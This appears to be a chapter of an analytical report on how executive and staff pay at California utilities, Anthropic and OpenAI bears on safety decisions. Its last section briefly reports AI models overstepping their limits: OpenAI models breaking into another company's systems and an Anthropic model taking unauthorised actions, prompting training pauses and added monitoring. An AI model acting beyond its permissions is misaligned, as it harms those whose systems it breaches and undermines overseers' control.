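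The law requires bonuses to depend on safety measures that are measurable and enforceable. It limits guaranteed cash pay, bans guaranteed bonuses, and makes executives wait at least three years for a significant part of their pay. It also suggests, but does not require, tying all incentive pay to safety or cancelling all of it if the company causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone.

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety has used its power to demand changes to utilities' executive pay plans. A list of filings in its *Executive Compensation* shows that regulators rejected the plan of Bear Valley, a small utility, in April 2021 and approved a revised one that August. PG&E revised its 2022 and 2023 plans twice each before they were approved. Consumer advocates, including TURN and the state's Public Advocates Office, filed comments on the utilities' plans in 2020 and 2021, and several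 of the companies replied.

Regulators can approve plans late. PG&E submitted its 2023 plan on 13 March, and the regulator approved it on 20 September, almost nine months into the year it covered. By then, executives had made most of that year's decisions. An AI developer could release several models during a delay that long.

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety judges the design of a utility's executive pay plan and leaves the payouts to the company. It does not set or approve executives' salaries, according to *Energy Safety Approves Executive Compensation Structures for PG&E, SCE, SDG&E, and BVES*. In a briefing, PG&E (2026) describes how its directors oversee the safety measures that affect its executives' pay. A company could therefore win approval for a demanding plan and then score its executives generously.

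California also tries to limit this through reporting requirements. Every year, large utilities must publish up to ten years of data on each official safety measure, say which measures affect managers' pay, and describe how they guard against bias. PG&E must also report to regulators every quarter on its wildfire plan and its board safety committee's recommendations, according to another PG&E filing (2026). With ten years of figures, outsiders can see whether a target is less demanding than the company's past results, which they couldn't do for most of the ESG targets researchers have studied.

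The regulator adopted the first version of its current guidelines for pay plans in April 2025 and published a draft of the second version in May 2026. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the pay rules on wildfires, which would be difficult because the same law also required wildfire plans and the number of fires depends heavily on the weather.

AB 1054 gives boards a financial reason to adopt safety-linked pay, which most otherwise lack. A government could similarly offer AI developers some protection from liability in return for an approved pay plan. But the protection could weaken the incentive that the plan was meant to create. If a certificate makes it easier to pass the cost of a fire on to customers, shareholders, including executives who own shares, have less to lose from a fire. The exchange would improve safety only if the pay plan and the certificate's other conditions increased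 companies' caution more than the reduced liability decreased it.

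## What AI developers' filings show about pay

California's electricity companies must get a regulator to approve how they pay their executives. AI developers face no such rule, so outsiders knew little about pay at Anthropic until it prepared to list its shares. It filed its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors, with the SEC on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

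A day later Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares on offer, so the listing itself barely reduced insiders' stakes.

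### Pay without a bonus

Anthropic's prospectus gives the pay of three executives: chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and chief financial officer Krishna Rao. The figures below come from *Anthropic IPO*, a Financial Express account of the filing.

| | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Krishna Rao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary received in 2025 | $654,167 | $654,167 | $706,250 |
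| RSUs granted in 2025 | $9.26 million | $9.26 million | None |
| Options granted in 2025 | $4.03 million | $4.03 million | None |
| Other pay in 2025 | $4.01 million | $2.46 million | $14,000 |
| Total for 2025 | $17.96 million | $16.41 million | $720,250 |
| Yearly salary by late 2026 | $1.38 million | $1.38 million | $1.25 million |
| Options granted in 2026 | 1,431,490 | 1,431,490 | 1,122,840 |
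| RSUs granted in 2026 | 2,911,440 | 2,911,440 | 1,862,140 |

Salary, equity and the other items add up to each Anthropic executive's total pay for 2025, so none of them received an annual bonus. Neither Financial Express nor NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* describes an award that depends on safety, though short press articles could omit a small one. To give safety a weight in annual bonuses, as Microsoft does with security, Anthropic's board would apparently have to create the bonuses first.

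The totals also understate what the equity is now worth, because companies report an award at its estimated value on the day they grant it. Each Amodei's 2025 RSUs and options appear in the table at $13.3 million, but at the $83 offering price they would be worth about $222 million if all of them vest. On the same basis, the 2026 awards would be worth about $335 million to each Amodei and $228 million to Rao, and salary is less than 1% of any of these amounts.

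Anthropic said in its prospectus that it pays executives mostly in equity to retain them and to align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally weigh shareholders' financial interests against other aims. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists two: the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Equity rewards executives for serving shareholders' financial interests, but rewards them for serving the other two aims only when investors care about those aims as well.

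### What executives could lose after a mistake

Anthropic's executives receive their RSUs only if they stay at the company for a set period and the SEC has declared the registration of its public offering effective. Private companies often use the second condition so that staff don't owe tax on shares they can't yet sell.

The registration condition is a gate, because none of these RSUs could vest until it was met, however long the executive had stayed. Each Amodei's 2025 grant began to meet the service condition in February 2026, at a rate of one-twelfth per quarter. By the time the offering went ahead, three instalments had met the service condition but not the registration condition. They totalled about 429,000 RSUs, worth about $36 million at the offering price.

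Until November, the executives had a strong reason to avoid anything that would delay the listing. That gave them some reason to be cautious, since a serious accident would have delayed it, but also a reason not to publish an alarming test result, which might have delayed it too. The listing condition shows that executives will accept an all-or-nothing condition on equity worth tens of millions of dollars, at least when they expect to meet it soon. They would be less likely to accept a safety condition that they thought they might fail.

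Anthropic has limited power to take back pay after a mistake. Its clawback policy lets it recover pay after a financial restatement, which American listing rules already cover. Anthropic's executives earn their equity by staying at the company and completing its stock market listing, so a correction to last year's profit would not affect whether they had earned it. If the policy goes no further than the rules require, it would recover little or nothing from this equity. Microsoft's policy also covers misconduct.

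Executives may not hedge their shares by buying contracts that pay out if the price falls. They also may not pledge shares as security for a loan, and they can trade only in set periods each quarter. These rules keep executives exposed to a drop in the share price, including one caused by an accident. But the rules don't put more than the value of the shares at risk, and economic theory suggests this is far too little when the harm falls mostly on outsiders.

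In October 2026 all three executives signed new severance agreements. If Anthropic dismisses them without cause, or they resign for good reason, each Amodei receives two years' salary and Rao receives one year's. All three also receive 12 extra months of vesting on their time-based equity. If the board removed a chief executive after a dangerous release, she could therefore leave with another year of shares, unless the agreement's definition of "cause" covered what she had done. The same clause could protect an executive dismissed for refusing to release a model. For an executive with large awards, the extra vesting is worth far more than the salary.

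### Rao's 14 million options

Rao joined Anthropic in April 2024 and received 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each. A quarter of them vested after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years.

If Anthropic gave Rao an annual bonus equal to his $1.25 million salary and made 30% of it depend on safety, he would lose $375,000 if he missed every safety target. Transocean used a 25% safety weight before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Insiders including Rao sold shares at about $25.90 in a tender offer in April 2026, according to another Financial Express article. A 1% change from that price is about 26 cents a share, or $3.6 million on 14 million options, which is about ten times the safety part of the bonus.

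The comparison changes quickly with the share price:

| Date | Share price | Effect of a 1% change on 14 million options | Multiple of a $375,000 safety bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $2.38 | $0.33 million | 0.9 |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | $2.5 million | 7 |
| April 2026 (tender offer) | $25.90 | $3.6 million | 10 |
| November 2026 (offering) | $83.00 | $11.6 million | 31 |
| 19 November 2026 (first close) | $97.17 | $13.6 million | 36 |

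The first two prices are values Anthropic used for its own awards, so they aren't directly comparable with what investors later paid. Even so, a safety bonus that matched a 1% move in price in June 2025 would have been trivial 17 months later, even with its terms unchanged. The study of metal mines led to a similar conclusion, that penalties for accidents must grow in proportion to the rewards for output.

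A board could prevent this by setting the safety portion as a number of shares. In June 2025, $375,000 would have bought about 157,600 shares at $2.38. At the offering price, those shares would be worth $13.1 million, slightly more than the change in the value of Rao's options from a 1% move in the share price.

Rao's holding differs from the 14 million in the example. He exercised 76,980 options in 2025 and sold some shares in the tender offer, and his 2026 awards added almost 3 million options and RSUs. At the end of September he held about 9.5 million shares and options exercisable within 60 days. A 1% change in the share price from the offering price would change the value of those alone by $7.9 million, or 21 times the safety bonus.

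One percent is also a small move for a company like this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the value of Anthropic implied by prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by about 4% when its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. He thinks traders had already expected much of the bad news. A 4% fall from the offering price would cut the value of 14 million options by $46 million, about 124 times the safety bonus.

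These ratios may exaggerate how strongly equity affects people who are already rich. At the offering price, 14 million options exercisable at $1.30 were worth more than $1.1 billion. Someone with that much money might not care much about another $11.6 million, but might still care about his standing with the board. The ratios are therefore better evidence that a safety bonus would have little financial effect than that executives will try to raise the share price at every opportunity.

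A chief financial officer doesn't normally decide whether a model is safe to release. The seven co-founders, who have more say, each hold around 240 million shares, so a 1% change in the share price from the offering price would be worth about $199 million to each of them. If the Amodeis had the same hypothetical bonus as Rao, its safety portion would be $414,000, about 1/480 of that amount. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but a 1% change would still raise or lower the value of the shares each plans to keep by about $40 million.

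The type of equity matters as well as the amount. Options usually encourage risk, but Rao's hiring grant barely does. He can buy shares at $1.30, so a 10% fall in the share price from $83 would cut the value of his options by 10.2%, almost the same loss as on the shares themselves. Anthropic does not grant options at a discount, so holders of new options would start with no gain to lose. The research on chief executives linked that kind of pay to more workplace violations, so future grants at Anthropic could encourage more risk than the founders' and early employees' holdings do.

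### When staff can sell

Anthropic's staff had sold shares twice before the listing. In May 2025 the company offered to buy up to 20% of the holdings of current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million each. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* put the company's valuation in that sale at $61.5 billion.

The second sale, which ended in the April 2026 tender offer, valued Anthropic at about $350 billion. Outside investors set aside $5 billion to $6 billion to buy the shares, and anyone with a year's service could sell, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. But the investors couldn't buy as many shares as they wanted, because staff chose to keep them. In *Novos milionários* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame, citing Bloomberg, took this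 as a sign that employees expected a higher price after a listing.

An engineer who kept 10,000 shares in April, when she could have sold them for $259,000, had shares worth $830,000 at the offering price seven months later. But keeping them also gave her more to lose from anything that might lower the price, such as an accident or a decision to hold back a model that customers wanted.

The listing gave staff a much larger market for their shares, but most of them can't sell freely yet. Most existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, a period that would end in mid-May 2027. The co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company agreed to wait up to a year. The Tech Portal reports several exceptions covering about 3.6 billion shares in total, including one that allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

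These agreements, known as lock-ups, exist mainly to stop heavy selling from depressing the price after a listing. Like deferral, they make the holder wait, but there is no malus, since the shares already belong to her and the company can't cancel them if a model she approved causes harm. The wait is also short. Founders can sell after one year, but British bank regulators found that less than half of bad outcomes came to light within three years of the decision.

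A listing also puts new pressure on managers to meet analysts' forecasts. In the research on earnings forecasts, companies had more injuries when they met or narrowly beat expectations. Analysts now publish forecasts for Anthropic too. By the end of September, it had agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the next year's bills don't threaten its survival. But Anthropic can pay the later ones only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, which gives managers a reason to release products on schedule.

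Anthropic can keep issuing equity to its staff on a large scale. A new plan allows it to make more shares available each year from 2027 to 2036, up to 5% of the shares outstanding. At the offering price, 5% of the company was worth about $55 billion. A separate plan allows employees to spend up to 15% of their pay on shares at a 15% discount. The board could therefore attach safety conditions to many new awards without changing old ones.

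### Who could add a safety condition

Anthropic's compensation committee can change executives' pay. Its chair is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, according to Financial Express. Semler Brossy, a pay consultancy, advises the committee.

Narasimhan also sits on the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Serving on both committees could be useful because he can set pay using safety information he has examined himself. After the Texas City explosion, investigators found that BP's executives had relied on injury rates and overlooked signs of a worse danger. Narasimhan could still rely on managers to decide which information reaches the safety committee.

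Narasimhan also has money at stake. He and his wife own a company that bought almost $10 million of Anthropic's preferred shares, and his total holding of 176,050 shares was worth about $14.6 million at the offering price. A 1% change in that price changes the value of his holding by $146,000, more than the $130,000 a year in cash that he would receive as a director and committee chair. Under Anthropic's new policy, outside directors also receive $325,000 in RSUs each year.

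Narasimhan joined the board as a nominee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help keep the company to its public mission. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The trustees are paid differently from the directors they elect. Each receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, receives another $25,000. Their pay can't depend on Anthropic's profits or on any action the company takes, and they can't buy or hold its shares.

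This is the clearest example at an AI developer of the proposal that people who guard against risk be paid in cash. It also resembles the flat fee that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, though that money came from a central pool. Anthropic funds the trust directly and paid it $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. The trustees choose most of the directors but don't decide on releases or set pay, and the directors who make those decisions can own shares. The trust could nominate directors with no shares, but they would start to receive equity under the standard director policy unless Anthropic changed it.

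Employees who take cash instead of equity miss out on large gains when the share price rises fast. A risk evaluator who accepted $200,000 in cash in February 2026 instead of RSUs at $17.66 each would have given up about 11,300 RSUs, worth $940,000 at the offering price. Anthropic could raise her salary to compensate, but it couldn't know in advance how much would be enough. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was already offering base salaries above $400,000 to compete for talent.

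Public shareholders have little influence over pay. Through Founder LLC, the seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A majority of the seven decides how to vote that share, so four founders can settle those matters, presumably including the advisory vote on executive pay. That vote would cover the pay of two of the seven, the Amodeis.

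The trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the usual requirements. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, The Standard reported. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms. Most large American companies now elect every director each year, which makes boards more responsive to shareholders' demands on pay. A staggered board could keep either an unpopular safety condition or a generous pay plan in place for longer.

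The control that protects the founders from investors could also protect a safety policy that costs money. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The warning is compatible with his view, since it describes what the directors are free to do, not what they intend.

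Employees may have a say in whether the trust keeps its power. Anthropic created a special class of shares for staff other than the founders, with no financial value and votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, presumably through these shares. If he is right, employees' equity can affect how they vote on the trust as well as how they do their jobs. An employee with $5 million in ordinary shares might vote to overrule trustees who wanted to delay a profitable model. She might instead vote to defend the company's mission, but that would go against her financial interest.

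### OpenAI and the listed technology companies

Outsiders know much less about pay at OpenAI. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential prospectus and that "it may be a while" before it went further. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a company's accounts and pay tables before the public can see them. Altman plans to wait until 2027, so investors and researchers may not learn for some time whether any of his or his colleagues' pay depends on safety.

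Most of the information that has emerged about OpenAI concerns share sales. It has held them routinely, including one in 2025 in which holders sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, as The Business Times reported. That was more than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors offered Anthropic's staff the following year. Regular sales let OpenAI's staff profit from a rising valuation without a listing, much as employees of a listed company can. Each sale also reduces how much of their wealth they would stand to lose if the company later had a disaster.

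Microsoft has gone further than Anthropic by making a small part of its executives' bonuses depend on cybersecurity. It also ties its chief executive's stock awards to performance, so its board could add a safety measure to them fairly easily. Anthropic's executives earn their equity mainly by staying at the company. This avoids rewarding them for hitting a revenue target by a set date, a reward that might tempt them to hurry a release.

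Anthropic's committee will find few useful precedents at other companies. Pearl Meyer's review found that companies that tie executives' pay to AI mostly reward its adoption, and ESG targets carry very little weight at information technology companies. A consultant who compared Anthropic with its peers would have little reason to recommend giving safety a large weight in pay, so any such proposal would probably have to come from the directors.

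## What staff have done when money and caution pulled apart

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much its executives gain when the share price rises, but not whether those gains affect anyone's judgement. No one appears to have tested this experimentally on AI staff. The evidence is what people at these companies did when caution could cost them money, and what they have said about their motives. Most of it has more than one explanation. Someone who acts cautiously may be protecting her reputation or already be rich, and someone who doesn't may sincerely think the danger is small.

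### Cash or shares for risk evaluators

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Adam Scholl argued that AI companies should pay their risk evaluators in cash. Nearly everyone at these companies, including evaluators, received much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Scholl thought cash was a simple way to avoid this conflict of interest.

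Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research replied with the strongest objection he knew. When an evaluator owns shares, a warning costs her money, so colleagues have more reason to believe her, an effect economists call costly signaling. If the company treats her as a normal employee, colleagues may also feel more loyalty to her and be less likely to see her as part of a rival "AI safety" camp. Greenblatt didn't necessarily endorse this argument. He thought a lot depended on whether warnings fail because evaluators don't give them or because the rest of the company doesn't listen.

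As an invented example, suppose evaluators paid in cash report 90% of serious problems and managers act on half of those reports. The company then deals with 45% of serious problems. Evaluators with shares might report only 60%, but if managers act on 80% of those reports, the company deals with 48%. If a strict company rule instead leads managers to act on 90% of warnings, whoever gives them, the company deals with 81% of serious problems when evaluators are paid in cash and 54% when they have shares.

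Someone else in the discussion argued for such a rule, saying that the evaluator should estimate the risk objectively and the company should respond as it had decided in advance. If the evaluator's loyalty or sacrifice made a difference, they argued, the company's risk management was broken. Greenblatt agreed but didn't expect companies to reach this ideal. He would have been happy for evaluators to hold shares if he could be sure they were all incorruptible, but given what he knew about AI companies, he concluded that the companies should ideally pay evaluators in cash.

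Others worried about the cost. One participant estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large developers earned up to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing equity for a thousand of them would cost about $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and replacing equity for 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year by the same estimate. The estimate also implies cash salaries of about $300,000, whereas Anthropic's base salaries for some senior engineers had reached $350,000 to $850,000 by November 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Replacing equity would therefore probably cost more per person today.

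Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The obvious candidates are safety staff, red-teamers (who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and the company's leaders. One commenter also wanted to include board members and technical researchers with the power to act on what they find. A formal category would discourage people from moving between jobs, because a researcher who spent a year evaluating models might have to give up a year of equity. Cash pay would also come too late for the most senior decision-makers. Anthropic's co-founders already hold so many shares that the form of their future pay would hardly change their incentives.

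Another commenter suggested paying evaluators nothing until they were proved right, and then giving them a huge prize. This would exclude capable people who need a salary, and others could take advantage of evaluators who were short of money. It would also fail to reward the most useful warnings, because if a company heeds a warning and cancels a release, we may never learn whether the model would have caused harm.

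### Whether people notice the influence

In a later discussion, an Anthropic employee who holds shares wrote that the money had little effect on their decisions. They couldn't recall ever thinking about the value of their shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. They thought their friends, colleagues and secure, prestigious job biased them far more than the shares did. They also suggested that the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects people's views on these questions at least ten times as much as equity does.

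Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders should take this possibility seriously. The experiment with Indian loan officers supports the reply, since paying them for loan volume made their risk ratings more favourable even though nobody paid them for the ratings. Even honest testimony from people who hold shares is therefore weak evidence that the shares don't influence them.

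If the employee is right about social pressure, though, paying evaluators in cash would solve only part of the problem, because their colleagues would still have a lot to lose. Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity after the listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, or at most $17 million for the rest if the total includes the seven co-founders. Most employees probably hold much less than the average, but an evaluator who recommends cancelling a release could still be asking her colleagues to give up life-changing sums.

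The discussion also distinguished between audiences inside and outside a company. Inside, an evaluator with shares can tell colleagues that a delay will cost her money too. Outsiders find it hard to tell what is in a company's interest, and many believe AI companies talk about human extinction because it is good for business. They are more likely to trust someone who doesn't own shares. Equity might therefore be of some use to an evaluator who warns managers, but one who advises a regulator would be better off without it.

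### How OpenAI's staff responded

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The crisis put in doubt a pending tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and the tender offer later went ahead.

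Staff had a clear financial reason to sign, but the letter is poor evidence that they put money ahead of caution. The directors hadn't said they dismissed Altman over a safety problem, so employees weren't being asked to choose between safety and their shares. Many were loyal to him, or angry that the board had explained so little. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so threatening to quit was less risky, and refusing to sign became awkward once most colleagues had signed. It would help to know whether people with few shares were less likely to sign.

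The letter shows that employees can defeat a board that has the legal power to restrain their company. Anthropic's founders and employees may have similar power over its Long-Term Benefit Trust, because all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita, who co-wrote the critique of ESG pay, told NPR that they could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Paying a few dozen evaluators in cash wouldn't prevent that, because thousands of other employees would still hold shares.

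OpenAI also used equity to discourage criticism. It asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to disclose confidential information or disparage the company. Those who refused, or later broke the agreement, risked losing vested equity that could be worth far more than their salaries.

After the agreements became public in May 2024, Altman wrote that he was "embarrassed" and that the company would change them, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But the threat of losing equity could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

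Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that spring. He said the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's reversal removed the threat to his shares, but he could not have known that when he decided. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

Kokotajlo's refusal shows that a large stake doesn't keep everyone quiet. It's hard to know how many others stayed quiet because of their stake. Those who signed and said nothing are hard to count, and some of them may have had nothing critical to say or may have signed without thinking about it.

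That June, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies not to enforce non-disparagement agreements or retaliate against whistleblowers. Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously, even though Altman had promised about two weeks earlier to change the agreements. They may not have trusted the promise, or they may have feared losing their jobs and their unvested shares, since the promise protected only vested equity.

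### Leaving before the shares vest

The clearest recent case of someone giving up money is Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of AI training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees there must stay for six before any of their shares vest. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his warning that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

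Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He evidently thought the public would trust him more without the shares, as we would expect from the distinction between audiences.

He could have kept some of his equity by waiting only two more months. Suppose a researcher receives 20,000 RSUs that vest over four years, with the first eighth vesting after six months. If she left just after that, she would keep 2,500 shares, worth $207,500 at Anthropic's offering price, but give up the other 17,500, worth $1.45 million. Most of the cost of resigning in protest is therefore the equity a person would have earned by staying, and researchers who leave after several years give that up too.

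Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which may have made it easier for him to leave Anthropic. It also gave him a reason not to criticise OpenAI, but he did so anyway. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what pressure to race would do in future. His case shows that a person can give up equity, but it isn't an example of equity corrupting a decision at Anthropic.

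Many colleagues agreed with him and stayed. "It's what we've all been saying," an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his warning, and some staff urged top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. A worried employee may reasonably think she can do more good inside the company, where she can argue with the people making decisions. So the fact that they stayed doesn't show that their shares kept them from resigning, even though both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning stock-market listings.

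Resignations over safety also leave a less worried staff behind. If 20 of a company's 100 evaluators are very worried and ten of them resign, the share of very worried evaluators falls from 20% to about 11%. Equity that persuades worried employees to stay could therefore keep some caution in the company, even if it makes them slower to object. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months.

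On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. If money has been keeping worried people at Anthropic, more of them should resign after the lock-up ends in mid-May 2027. If they don't, equity was probably not their main reason for staying.

Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. In July 2026, employees of AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the letter as a call to prepare for slowing down if that proves necessary.

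The signatories were not asking their own employers to stop alone. If a slowdown applied to every developer, a company could keep its lead and much of its value, so an employee with shares could support the letter without expecting to lose much. Altman likewise told staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The letter and the remark may both reflect real concern about the danger, but neither shows that anyone would accept a loss their competitors didn't share.

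### When companies hold models back

Company decisions are weaker evidence about how individuals behave, but the people who make them hold some of the largest stakes. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behavior. The researchers probably held equity, but they seem to have objected to the release anyway, and their managers listened.

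By then, however, a release could also have lowered OpenAI's value. In July its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and other developers had since disclosed similar incidents. Another attack by a newly released model could have driven away customers and brought stricter regulation, so OpenAI's shareholders had reason to want a delay too. Astra doesn't show how staff would behave if the harm were unlikely, slow to appear or hard to trace.

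Anthropic's pauses that summer have a similar explanation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which it runs its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company that cared only about its valuation might have done the same after a public embarrassment.

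Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, is a better test because it did not follow an accident. Dario Amodei said the company would put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches human values and intentions). He wrote that there had been no specific incident and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

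Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, it would be about half the lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. They might otherwise have improved its products, so the delay sets the company back more than a change of date alone would.

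However, the delay doesn't stop Anthropic from selling its existing models. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). In the same essay, Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try waiting only 14 days on its own. The gap suggests that even a willing company will be much less cautious while its rivals are free to continue.

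Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. The gain of $14.57 a share added about $3.5 billion to the value of each co-founder's holding in a day. If the delay caused the rise, caution and money were not in conflict.

Other news may explain it. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed the rumours, which may still have excited investors. Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how much more capable than humans AI should become, which may have made Anthropic's delay look less risky. Judging Amodei's motives depends on what he expected before the market opened, which nobody outside the company knows.

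Amodei had possible reasons other than safety to delay the model. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. The delay was a way to answer them. He was also asking Congress for laws on the pace of development, and a company that already works more slowly has less to lose from such laws than its competitors.

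The timing also made the decision easier. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion, and employees had already been able to sell some shares. A delay announced in October could have reduced the offering price. But staff and founders still held most of their shares, so the announcement put their own money at risk.

The decision may also reflect who runs Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI to build a company that prioritized safety, and at the listing Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). People who choose such a company may make sacrifices that others wouldn't. The same large stakes might have a worse effect at a developer whose leaders had never worried about catastrophe.

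Anthropic's earlier record is less favourable. A critic writing in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* in June 2026 pointed out that its commitment to pause weakened as its value grew. Its 2023 safety policy, written when it was worth about $4 billion, implicitly required it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Traders on a prediction market once put the chance of a pause at about a third, but by June they put it at about 2%.

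Anthropic's value rose as competition did, so this doesn't prove that money caused the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI, an AI policy research institute, largely agreed that a company acting alone faces this problem. The November delay showed that Anthropic could still slow down without being obliged to. Whether six weeks would count as the pause the traders meant depends on the terms of their bet.

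The same critic argued that markets reward visible safety. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, losing a $200 million contract, and offered its powerful Mythos model only to selected organisations. Its valuation still rose to $965 billion by late May. The essay *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* accepts that restricting Mythos could look like publicity before a stock market listing, but attributes the decision mainly to real concern.

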